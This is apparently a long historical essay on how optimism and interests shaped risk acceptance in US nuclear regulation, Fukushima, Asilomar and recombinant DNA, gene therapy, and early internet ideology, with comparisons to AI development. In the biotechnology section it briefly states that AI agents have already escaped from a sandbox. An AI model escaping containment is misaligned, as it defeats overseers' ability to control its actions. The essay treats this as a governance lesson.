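The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and ensuring that it was safe. The commissioners worried about regulating too much. One of them, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1964 the AEC had about 7,000 employees, of whom 339 worked on regulation. In 1967 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

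Observers noticed the conflict of interest soon after the law passed. The AEC and Congress decided against a separate regulator, partly because there were too few qualified nuclear engineers to staff two agencies. But in 1957 Congress strengthened an outside check, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts from universities and laboratories. The committee had been more cautious than the AEC's staff about a proposed advanced reactor. Congress required it to review every application for a nuclear plant and required the AEC to publish the committee's advice.

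That year Congress was also considering who should pay for a nuclear accident, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. The analysts imagined a reactor about thirty miles from a major city, producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In their worst case, half of the radioactive material produced by fission escaped into the air. They estimated this could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

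The analysts had no reliable way to calculate the probability of a major release, so they asked experts. Some refused to give a number, and the others estimated between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The analysts took the most pessimistic estimate, assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, and calculated an average of three deaths a year, or about one chance in 50 million for each American. Car accidents were then about 10,000 times as likely to kill someone. But the comparison depends on a guess about the probability, and the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" how low it was (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

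The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, made $560 million available to compensate the victims of an accident, most of it from the government, and capped liability at that total. The cap was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The manufacturers had insisted on protection. General Electric told Congress that without it the company would stop work on the Dresden plant, which it was building in Illinois for a Chicago utility. Its executives may well have shared the hopes behind Atoms for Peace, but they were not willing to risk the company on them.

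South Korea's limit was far lower, at about $6.2 million in 1975. The country was still poor then, but *Containing the Atom* puts its 2001 limit at 50 billion won, or about $40 million, against an American total of about $10 billion. Some of that gap arose because more than a hundred American reactors shared the cost. Despite their different visions, both governments left the public to bear most of the loss from a very large accident. This suggests that wanting a nuclear industry influenced the limits more than how officials imagined it.

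WASH-740 became a favourite text of the industry's opponents. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, and the new estimates were worse because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC hoped that a low probability would make these numbers less alarming and hired a contractor to calculate one. Reactors had run for so few years that the contractor could say only that a major accident should happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A different method, which relied partly on judgement, gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the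 agency did not publish the update.

By the early 1970s the AEC was losing its credibility. In 1971 a federal court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. At hearings on emergency cooling the next year, opponents accused it of stifling a staff member who disagreed with its position. Even members of the Joint Committee, long its allies, were interested in breaking it up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the NRC and moved the AEC's promotional work to another agency, twenty years after Congress had made the AEC responsible for both regulation and promotion (Walker and Wellock, 2024, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024*).

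### Reactors five times larger than any in operation

In the early 1960s American engineers had experience only with reactors that produced about 200 megawatts of electricity or less. In December 1962 a group of New England utilities ordered a 550-megawatt reactor from Westinghouse. The next year General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company would supply everything, including the licences, so in theory the utility had only to turn a key. General Electric expected to lose money on this "turnkey" contract but hoped to show that nuclear electricity could be cheaper than electricity from coal.

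Westinghouse copied the offer. The two companies sold twelve turnkey plants over the next three years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. General Electric ended its programme in June 1966, and Westinghouse followed. By then other buyers were coming forward, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility in coal country, which announced plans that year for two 1,065-megawatt reactors at Browns Ferry, Alabama. American utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49 per cent of the generating capacity they ordered. Between the Oyster Creek order and the plant's opening in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for thirty-eight larger plants, twenty-eight of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

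Manufacturers called the practice "design by extrapolation". They had used it for coal plants since the early 1950s, apparently with success, and they built large margins of error into their calculations. By the late 1960s the largest coal plants were disappointing their owners. One utility executive told an interviewer he had hoped the new machines would run like the old ones, but "they sure as hell don't." The head of reactor licensing at the Atomic Energy Commission complained in November 1966 that his staff was already "swamped".

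That year, experts reviewing large reactors planned for Dresden and for Indian Point, New York, realised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment building. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke about how far down the core would go. Until then, the AEC had relied on containment to hold even in the worst accident. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said the industry now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors were still safe.

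Some members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted stronger containment. General Electric instead proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused to drop its containment requirement, but its task force accepted the industry's solution, and the AEC loosened its draft rules. The 1965 draft required the containment to survive even if the emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin". The AEC also moved its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. Because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur", an industry association thought research on extreme accidents was unnecessary.

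By changing these rules, the AEC accepted more danger. Hope for nuclear abundance alone can't explain the change, because officials were just as hopeful in 1965. Since then, the size of the reactors and the number of companies with money committed to them had changed.

Hope had more to do with the rush to order plants. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* recounts that before 1963 industry and government generally agreed that nuclear power would not compete with fossil fuel until the 1970s. A 1962 AEC report more optimistically suggested that nuclear plants might supply half of the country's electricity by 2000. General Electric's chairman had called the atom "the power of the future" in the 1950s, and the company's willingness to sell plants at a loss makes sense only if it expected a large market later. The turnkey prices then persuaded several utilities that the market already existed. The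 sociology of expectations describes this loop, which required the companies to believe in future profits but did not require them to believe that nuclear power would improve society.

### The accident that Japan did not plan for

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and destroyed the emergency generators that ran its cooling systems. The fuel in three reactors melted. International House of Japan (2026) lists several inquiries that followed, including those by an independent commission, the government and the parliament. All three found that Japan had failed to prepare for a severe accident. The head of the country's Nuclear Safety Commission told the parliamentary inquiry that it had been "a fundamental mistake not to consider a severe accident".

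Japanese officials denied the danger of nuclear accidents for decades. In 1974, when the government was offering subsidies to towns that would accept nuclear plants, its top atomic energy official told parliament that he was "100 percent confident" in the safety of the country's reactors. After Three Mile Island, the government put the probability of a similar accident in Japan at "almost zero". It published emergency guidelines in 1980, but they were not binding, and after Chernobyl it refused to update them, saying its arrangements were already "perfect". Critics call this belief the safety myth. It was strong partly because, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many Japanese people thought of peaceful nuclear power as the opposite of the bomb.

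The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, blamed institutions for the accident. In the English summary of its report, its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. The commission found collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, it described TEPCO's relationship with the regulator, NISA, as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its senior officials returned there after two or three years. It also had no power to make existing plants meet new standards.

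Regulatory capture and the safety myth reinforced each other. If a severe accident could not happen, a utility did not need to pay to prepare for one, and once officials had told a town that it was safe, an evacuation plan would have contradicted them. beSpacific's *Report* reprints a passage in which the commission traced the accident to systems that "supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions", which is consistent with both explanations.

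Capture cannot explain everything, though. Japan's parliament approved nuclear research in 1954, when the country had no nuclear industry to lobby for it. Opposition parties later attacked the government for weak safety regulation, but for decades they too accepted that Japan should use civilian nuclear power and could master it, with no obvious financial reason to do so. After the accident, Japan created a regulator independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But until March 2015 no outside body had to approve local evacuation plans, even though the chaotic 2011 evacuation had caused hundreds of deaths. The old confidence may have outlasted the captured regulator, or the pro-nuclear party that returned to power in December 2012 may have wanted reactors to restart soon.

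### Vision, money and the state

The free-market think tank AIER (2026) attributes the American record to subsidies. It calls nuclear power "a government-enabled industry" and points to the liability cap and the rules that let utilities recover the cost of new plants from their customers. These policies help explain why cautious utilities bought unproven reactors, but not why the government wanted the reactors in the 1950s, when conventional fuel met the country's needs and an industry symposium expected no quick profits for a decade.

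State interests better explain that early push. American officials wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and South Korea's first president, Syngman Rhee, asked a leading physicist in 1957 whether the country could build atomic bombs. These interests are hard to separate from visions, because reactors brought prestige only while people saw them as the mark of an advanced nation.

Comparing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards with the AEC offers a rough way to separate the effects of belief from those of self-interest. As Walker notes, the committee's members also wanted nuclear power to grow, but the committee had far less to gain than the AEC if it grew quickly. At least some of them asked for more caution than the AEC did, first over the advanced-design reactor and again over the China syndrome. This suggests that the vision they shared with the AEC did not by itself determine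 how much danger was acceptable.

The vision's influence is clearer in how officials treated bad news. In the enthusiasm of 1954, Congress had given the AEC a legal duty to build up the nuclear industry. The 1965 accident estimates endangered that work, although the AEC had no profits to lose by publishing them. A vision can therefore affect safety long after the first excitement has passed, because it gives an organisation a mission to protect. The same pattern fits Japan, where officials had staked their credibility on the claim that reactors were safe.

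In the 1950s the state pushed hesitant utilities towards nuclear power, whereas private AI companies are themselves the main promoters of their technology. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, and the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse either, despite its conflicts of interest. AI companies mostly release models under safety frameworks they have written themselves. Reactors also took years to build, which gave reviewers time to discover the China syndrome, in which a molten core melts through its containment, before the large plants started up. An AI company can follow one model with a more capable one within months. Like reactor designers, AI companies extrapolate, building larger systems before they fully understand the smaller ones. But nuclear engineers could calculate how much more radioactive material a larger core would hold, while AI developers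 have no comparable measure of how much more harm a more capable model could do.

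## Biotechnology

The nuclear industry kept ordering larger reactors after experts had found new dangers in them. Molecular biologists also expected great things of their technology, but in the 1970s they stopped some of their most promising experiments before anyone had been hurt.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Inside a bacterium, this DNA multiplies as the bacterium does, and the bacterium may produce the substance the added gene codes for, such as human insulin.

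### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford University, suggested in 1969 that bacteria could make human hormones in this way. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Janet Mertz, a Stanford student working for the biochemist Paul Berg, planned a step towards this. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. At a summer course in June 1971 she told her class that her laboratory was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering". Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people and telephoned Berg to object.

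Berg saw no real danger at first and hoped the work would help explain cancer. He changed his mind after consulting colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. Mertz had already told him she would not go on with it. She was worried about infection and also uneasy about developing genetic engineering at all.

Scientists already knew that SV40 could reach people by accident, because several million people had received early polio vaccine that contained it, apparently without any change in cancer rates. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) reports an argument about such dangers at a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.) Francis Black of Yale said that scientists who believed in their mission of controlling cancer ought to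 accept some risk, and that five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for the lives they could save. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no part in the work or in the fame it brought. Black's remark is a rare case of someone putting a number on the risk he would accept and justifying it by the benefit he hoped for.

That summer Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Scientists at the meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the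 ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or to the DNA of other viruses. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA.

The letter's signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed the technique together. Cohen's motives were apparently mixed. By one journalist's account, he worried that a committee of cancer researchers would single out his own field for restrictions, and he threatened to write a separate letter. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and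 everyone observed it.

### Matching the safeguards to the danger

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them it was more important to discuss the hazards than the benefits. The organisers had also asked the working groups to play down the benefits in their reports.

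The most useful idea at the meeting was biological containment, which the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner promoted. Until then, laboratories had relied on physical barriers such as filters and sealed cabinets. Brenner wanted scientists to develop bacteria and carriers for the new DNA that could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment.

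| Level | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
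| High | Some work with genes that could make a microbe more harmful | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They thought nobody should yet do certain experiments at any level of containment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

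The organisers acknowledged that the estimates of danger were mostly guesses, so they wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly, by a show of hands, that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed.

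An NIH advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants, because it paid for most of this research. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe, but the NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978.

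### Did the system work?

Berg later said that it had, writing in 2008 that Asilomar had allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The record supports much of this. Scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do, including some already under way, and the authorities loosened the rules after new evidence came in. By 1991, none of the dangers discussed at Asilomar had appeared. Fredrickson, writing that year, rightly refused to count this in the conference's favour because nobody there could have known it, and a reckless decision can also turn out well.

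The scientists' motives at Asilomar were less pure than Berg suggests. On the evening before the vote, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told them how courts might hold them liable for injuries and said that even the secretary of labor might end up controlling their research. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' talks strengthened the scientists' resolve to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. Fear of lawsuits and legislation therefore helped produce the agreement. That fear explains the 1974 letter less well, because few people outside the field had heard of the problem then, and publishing the letter was likely to attract politicians' attention.

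J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who wrote the chapter on Asilomar in Jasanoff and Kim's book, is more critical. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an article on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, he, Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists at Asilomar took it for granted that the research should go ahead and asked only how to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. By defining the problem as one they understood best, the scientists made themselves the people best qualified to solve it and left out questions about weapons, ownership and social effects.

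An episode from 1971 supports this reading. Berg described his planned experiments at a summer school in Sicily, and about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the ethics of genetic engineering. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the journalist John Lear, who reported that Berg would rather have discussed health hazards but could not get a word in. At Asilomar four years later, health hazards took up most of the programme.

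The organisers deliberately left weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. The organisers dropped the proposal, and Baltimore explained that some participants had treated it as a matter of free inquiry. By then the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to make weapons with the technique.

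Hurlbut is right that the organisers of Asilomar chose to exclude weapons, but it is much less clear that the choice made anyone less safe. Governments were also dealing with biological weapons elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. Even the treaty did not stop the Soviet programme, so a sentence in a conference statement would hardly have done so.

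His case is stronger on ownership. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Berg knew about the plan. In the Asilomar statement, scientists promised to share the safer bacteria freely but did not mention patents. In 1976 Boyer founded the company Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it control how people used the technology. Yi finds little evidence of such control afterward, when laboratories raced to copy the insulin gene and researchers at Boyer's university broke the new safety rules.

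Hurlbut and his co-authors overstate their case on the environment and industry when they write that the conference did not discuss the difference between laboratory and industrial scale. Its final statement warned of "serious problems" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, put off the riskiest large-scale experiments, and called for research on how altered organisms would survive in nature. But it had no plan for the deliberate release of such organisms. When companies began to sell genetically modified crops, people in many countries fought over who would own the seeds and what would happen to farmers, neither of which the conference had discussed.

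The scientists at Asilomar kept the initial decision among themselves. Berg chose the guests, and the lawyer Harold Green recalled in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five nonscientists invited to take part, though sixteen journalists came to report. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Few of the molecular biologists had worked with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist with that experience, later called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". But outsiders soon became involved. Towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated whether to allow the research, Congress considered several bills, and the NIH added members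 of the public to its advisory committee.

Berg's reading and Hurlbut's are compatible, and the narrow agenda may be one reason the meeting succeeded. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers should have invited more kinds of people, but admitted that doing so would have risked losing control of the issues. The belief that comes up most often in the record is that scientists should govern themselves. It made the organisers willing to stop, because they wanted to show that they could regulate their own work, but it also made them reluctant to let others decide what to discuss. It is not obvious that a vision of a better future led them to leave things out.

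Scientists have since used Asilomar to argue for that belief. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the conference's influence in Europe, describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization used the lesson of the 1970s to strengthen its position as an expert adviser. The academies that planned a 2015 summit on gene editing also cited Asilomar as a precedent.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

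Gene therapy, which treats disease by giving patients working copies of a gene, was one of the great hopes raised by recombinant DNA. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, controlled with medicine a genetic liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers gave him the gene inside an adenovirus, a virus that normally causes respiratory infections. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died on 17 September.

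The reaction at first seemed unforeseeable, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then found several warning signs. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* reports that the patient's ammonia level was too high and his liver function too poor for him to qualify for the trial. Earlier patients had suffered serious side effects, and monkeys had died after similar treatment at higher doses. The FDA charged that the team had changed the consent form without telling the agency, so that volunteers would not learn of the monkeys' deaths, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death*. In January 2000 the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene-therapy trials, according to Halim's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*.

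The institute's director, James Wilson, also had a financial interest in the treatment. Steinbrook notes in a chapter on the case that Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries, and held patents on using adenoviruses to carry genes. The Wall Street Journal later valued his shares at $13.5 million, though Wilson says he made much less. He denied that money had affected the study. The family sued. The university settled without accepting responsibility for the death, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science.

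Hope alone may explain the haste. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told WHYY, in *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, that Wilson's group had seen problems in the animal tests and believed they had adjusted for them. A scientist who sincerely expects a cure can dismiss a warning sign without thinking about his shares. Wilson had both hope and a financial stake, so the case cannot show which mattered more. The volunteers were hopeful too. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, Jesse's father writes that the family "totally dropped our guard" and later discovered that the treatment had never worked in anyone.

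The evidence of danger was far stronger in 1999 than in 1974, when Berg and his colleagues had no injured patients or dead animals to cite. Scientists nevertheless stopped work in 1974 and continued it in 1999. The expected benefit was large both times, so the size of people's hopes cannot explain the difference. In 1974 the whole field agreed to stop, so a laboratory could pause without losing a discovery to a rival. A gene-therapy team that stopped alone risked losing one. By 1999 there was also a formal oversight system, including the NIH committee that had adopted the Asilomar rules, but it depended on researchers reporting their own problems.

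### Synthetic biology and the return to Asilomar

In the 2000s a small group of engineers and biologists began promoting synthetic biology, which uses engineering principles to design organisms. Frow (2013) records in *Making big promises come true?* that its supporters promised an industrial revolution. Hilgartner used them as his example of people with a vanguard vision, a future that wider society had not yet adopted. They imagined biologists assembling organisms from standard parts, as engineers build electronic circuits. Some of them wanted the parts to be free for everyone, so ownership, which Asilomar had left out, was part of their vision from the start. Hilgartner objected that debates over patents usually concern which rules produce the most innovation, although the same rules also determine who gains power over a technology.

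*Discipline building in synthetic biology*, a study of the field's American founders, argues that utopian visions were more than "ideological wrapping" because they gave the new discipline an identity and helped to justify its existence when molecular biology could have developed in other directions. This is good evidence that a vision can help to create a field, but it does not show whether the people in the field then accept more danger.

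Drew Endy, a pioneer of synthetic biology, helped organise a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. About 300 people from six continents attended, according to a historian's essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with AI and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. The guests included artists, journalists and campaigners, but one critical participant, whose account GMWatch republished, thought that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology.

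The participants published 27 separate statements, which they called entreaties, instead of a single conclusion. Each needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. A participant from NC State wrote that the result was "not consensus" but a greater awareness of the human side of science, and stressed trust, humility and shared responsibility. The wider agenda answered many of Hurlbut's complaints about 1975. But the 2025 statements are a reference for anyone who wants to consult them, while the 1975 conference produced one set of rules, which a funding agency adopted the next day.

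### Why the biologists could stop

The 1974 pause began with a meeting of seven scientists. They could reach most of the laboratories able to do the experiments, because the field was small and its leading members knew one another. Cheating was also hard. As Fredrickson points out, scientists earn their reputations by publishing, so anyone who secretly broke the moratorium would have had to confess to claim the credit. Few AI companies can train the most capable models, which should make a similar agreement easier, but they compete across national borders and can use a new model internally for months without telling anyone.

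Public funding gave governments a way to enforce restraint without passing a law. The NIH could refuse grants to American laboratories, and French officials used their review of research grants to impose a similar moratorium in the summer of 1974. The leading AI companies depend on investors and customers, so no public agency can stop their work by withholding a grant. The biologists also paused before they had companies or products to protect. Boyer had a company two years after the letter, and the breach of the safety rules in the race for insulin suggests that a pause would have been harder to agree on by then. AI companies are well past that stage, although OpenAI has shown that a company can still pause briefly on its own.

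Weakened bacteria gave the biologists a way to resume their research. They could accept a delay more easily because they knew roughly what would end it and because the solution was scientifically interesting. AI developers have no equivalent, because nobody knows how to build a highly capable model that would be harmless if it escaped. Sandboxes resemble physical containment, but AI agents have already escaped from one. Containment would also solve only part of the problem, because AI companies make their money by releasing models to the public.

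## The internet

Internet companies usually released a service to the public and corrected it once problems appeared, whereas the biologists at Asilomar wrote their safety rules before they had anything to sell. Many of the people who built these services believed that connecting people was good in itself. Mark Zuckerberg, who started Facebook at Harvard in 2004, stated this belief more openly than most. The violence in Myanmar later tested it most severely.

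### Where the belief came from

In the early 1960s, many American students thought of computers as machines for armies and bureaucracies. Thirty years later, writers in California were praising them as tools of personal freedom. Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, traced the change in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He followed the circle around Stewart Brand, who in 1968 started the *Whole Earth Catalog* to offer tools and ideas to people living in communes. Many of these people had given up on politics and hoped to change society by changing minds. In 1985 Brand helped found the WELL, an early online discussion service, and people from the same circle later wrote for *Wired*.

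The French sociologist Patrice Flichy paid more attention to engineers. In *The Internet Imaginaire* (2007), he described how researchers designed networks to suit their own working lives, in which colleagues exchanged ideas as equals, and how others then promoted this as a model for everyone. Flichy also argued that a vision can at first help people imagine alternatives, but once they have settled on a technology, it can hide those alternatives and justify what exists.

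In *The Californian Ideology*, the British academics Barbrook and Cameron (1995) gave this outlook the name its critics still use. They described it as a mixture of hippie culture and free-market economics, held together by "profound faith" in the power of information technology to set people free. In this "digital utopia", they joked, everybody would be "both hip and rich". They listed social activists, students and academics among the believers, along with capitalists and "opportunistic politicians". If they were right, many people held the vision without owning shares in a technology company. But their essay was a polemic, and Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, call its title a buzzword that people have used against Silicon Valley for almost thirty years.

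John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote the most famous statement of the belief. On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which restricted indecent material online. Barlow (1996) responded from Davos the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." The American government had paid for the networks from which the internet grew, but Barlow called cyberspace "an act of nature" that no government could build like a public construction project.

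Barlow accepted that there would be "real conflicts" and "wrongs" online. He promised that users would deal with them "by our means", and expected rules to emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good. He did not explain who would act if the rules failed to appear.

### What Section 230 did

The law that angered Barlow also contained Section 230, which gave online companies much of the freedom he wanted. Two earlier court rulings had made it legally safer for these companies to ignore what their users wrote. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on its service, because it had not reviewed the material. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as the publisher of an anonymous user's attacks on a brokerage firm, because Prodigy tried to keep offensive messages off its boards.

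Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive. One part barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else had posted. Another part protected services that removed, in good faith, material they considered objectionable. Companies could still face federal criminal charges and copyright claims, and they were still responsible for whatever they wrote themselves.

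Cox and Wyden expected companies to use this protection to moderate more. They shared some of Barlow's optimism, since they made it national policy to keep the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but they relied on companies to keep order, whereas Barlow had wanted users to do it. Section 230 ended the penalty for moderating but did not create one for neglect, and in 1997 a federal appeals court decided that a service kept its protection even if it knew about a harmful post and was slow to remove it.

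Congress had also protected the nuclear industry from lawsuits, but the Price-Anderson Act at least provided money for victims, which Section 230 did not. Defenders of Section 230 reasonably reply that a service that could be sued over any post would delete lawful speech at the first complaint, and that small services could not afford to fight such cases.

### Moving fast

As his company prepared to sell shares to the public, Zuckerberg (2012) told investors in *Facebook IPO* that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" but "to make the world more open and connected". His reason, quoted in TechRadar's *10 things Zuckerberg's letter teaches us about Facebook*, was that people with more information "can make better decisions and have a greater impact". This reasoning holds only if the information is true and people use their greater impact well.

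In the same letter he explained the company's motto, "Move fast and break things". He wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. Fortune's *Inside Facebook* (2012) reported that the motto was on posters all over the company's campus, alongside "Done is better than perfect".

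Internet companies released changes often and learned from the results. Engineers typically gave a new feature to a small share of users and tracked measurements such as crashes, clicks and time spent. They extended the feature to everyone if the results were good and withdrew it if not. (AI companies make a related case for releasing models gradually.) This method works well for software faults, which show up quickly in the measurements and which engineers can undo. It works badly for hate speech, because a post that makes people angry can raise the same measurements that engineers treat as signs of success. If the post contributes to a killing, withdrawing the feature cannot reverse the harm.

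In 2014 Zuckerberg changed Facebook's motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", which addressed broken software but not harm to people. His 2026 proposal on biological risk from Meta's open AI models follows the earlier approach of releasing first and correcting later.

### "The Ugly"

On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, sent staff a memo titled "The Ugly". A day earlier a gunman had killed Antonio Perkins, a 28-year-old Chicago man, while Perkins was streaming live video on Facebook. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo in March 2018, and The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reprinted it in full.

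Bosworth began with the good that connection can do "if they make it positive", such as helping someone find love or saving a person close to suicide. He then turned to the harm it can do "if they make it negative", such as bullies driving someone to death or terrorists using Facebook's tools to plan an attack. He followed this with "And still we connect people." In both "if" phrases, "they" are the users, so his wording makes them responsible for the outcome.

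Bosworth's central claim was that "anything that allows us to connect more people more often" is good "de facto". If connection is good by definition, no harm it causes can count against it. Francis Black had at least put a number on the deaths he would accept for cancer research, so others could dispute it. Bosworth gave no number and no point at which Facebook should stop, so if we take him literally, he would have accepted any level of risk.

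From this premise he concluded that "all the work we do in growth is justified". His examples were Facebook's "questionable" methods of importing people's contacts, the "subtle language" that kept users searchable by friends, and the work he thought the company would probably have to do in China some day. The memo is direct evidence that a senior executive was willing to argue that the mission justified doubtful ways of growing. Because its examples concern privacy and politics, it is only indirect evidence of how Facebook decided what to do about violence.

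The second half of the memo is mostly about winning. Bosworth wrote that Facebook did not connect people for its stock price, adding "(ha!)", but a few lines later he wrote that the best products don't win and "the ones everyone use win". He thought Facebook would be less than half its size without aggressive growth tactics. He also had a professional interest in growth, since he ran the company's advertising product group before he took over its virtual-reality work in 2017, according to Matthew Ball's *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse*. Barlow thought that cyberspace would grow by itself if governments left it alone, whereas Bosworth wrote that the natural state of the world is "not connected", so somebody has to push to connect it.

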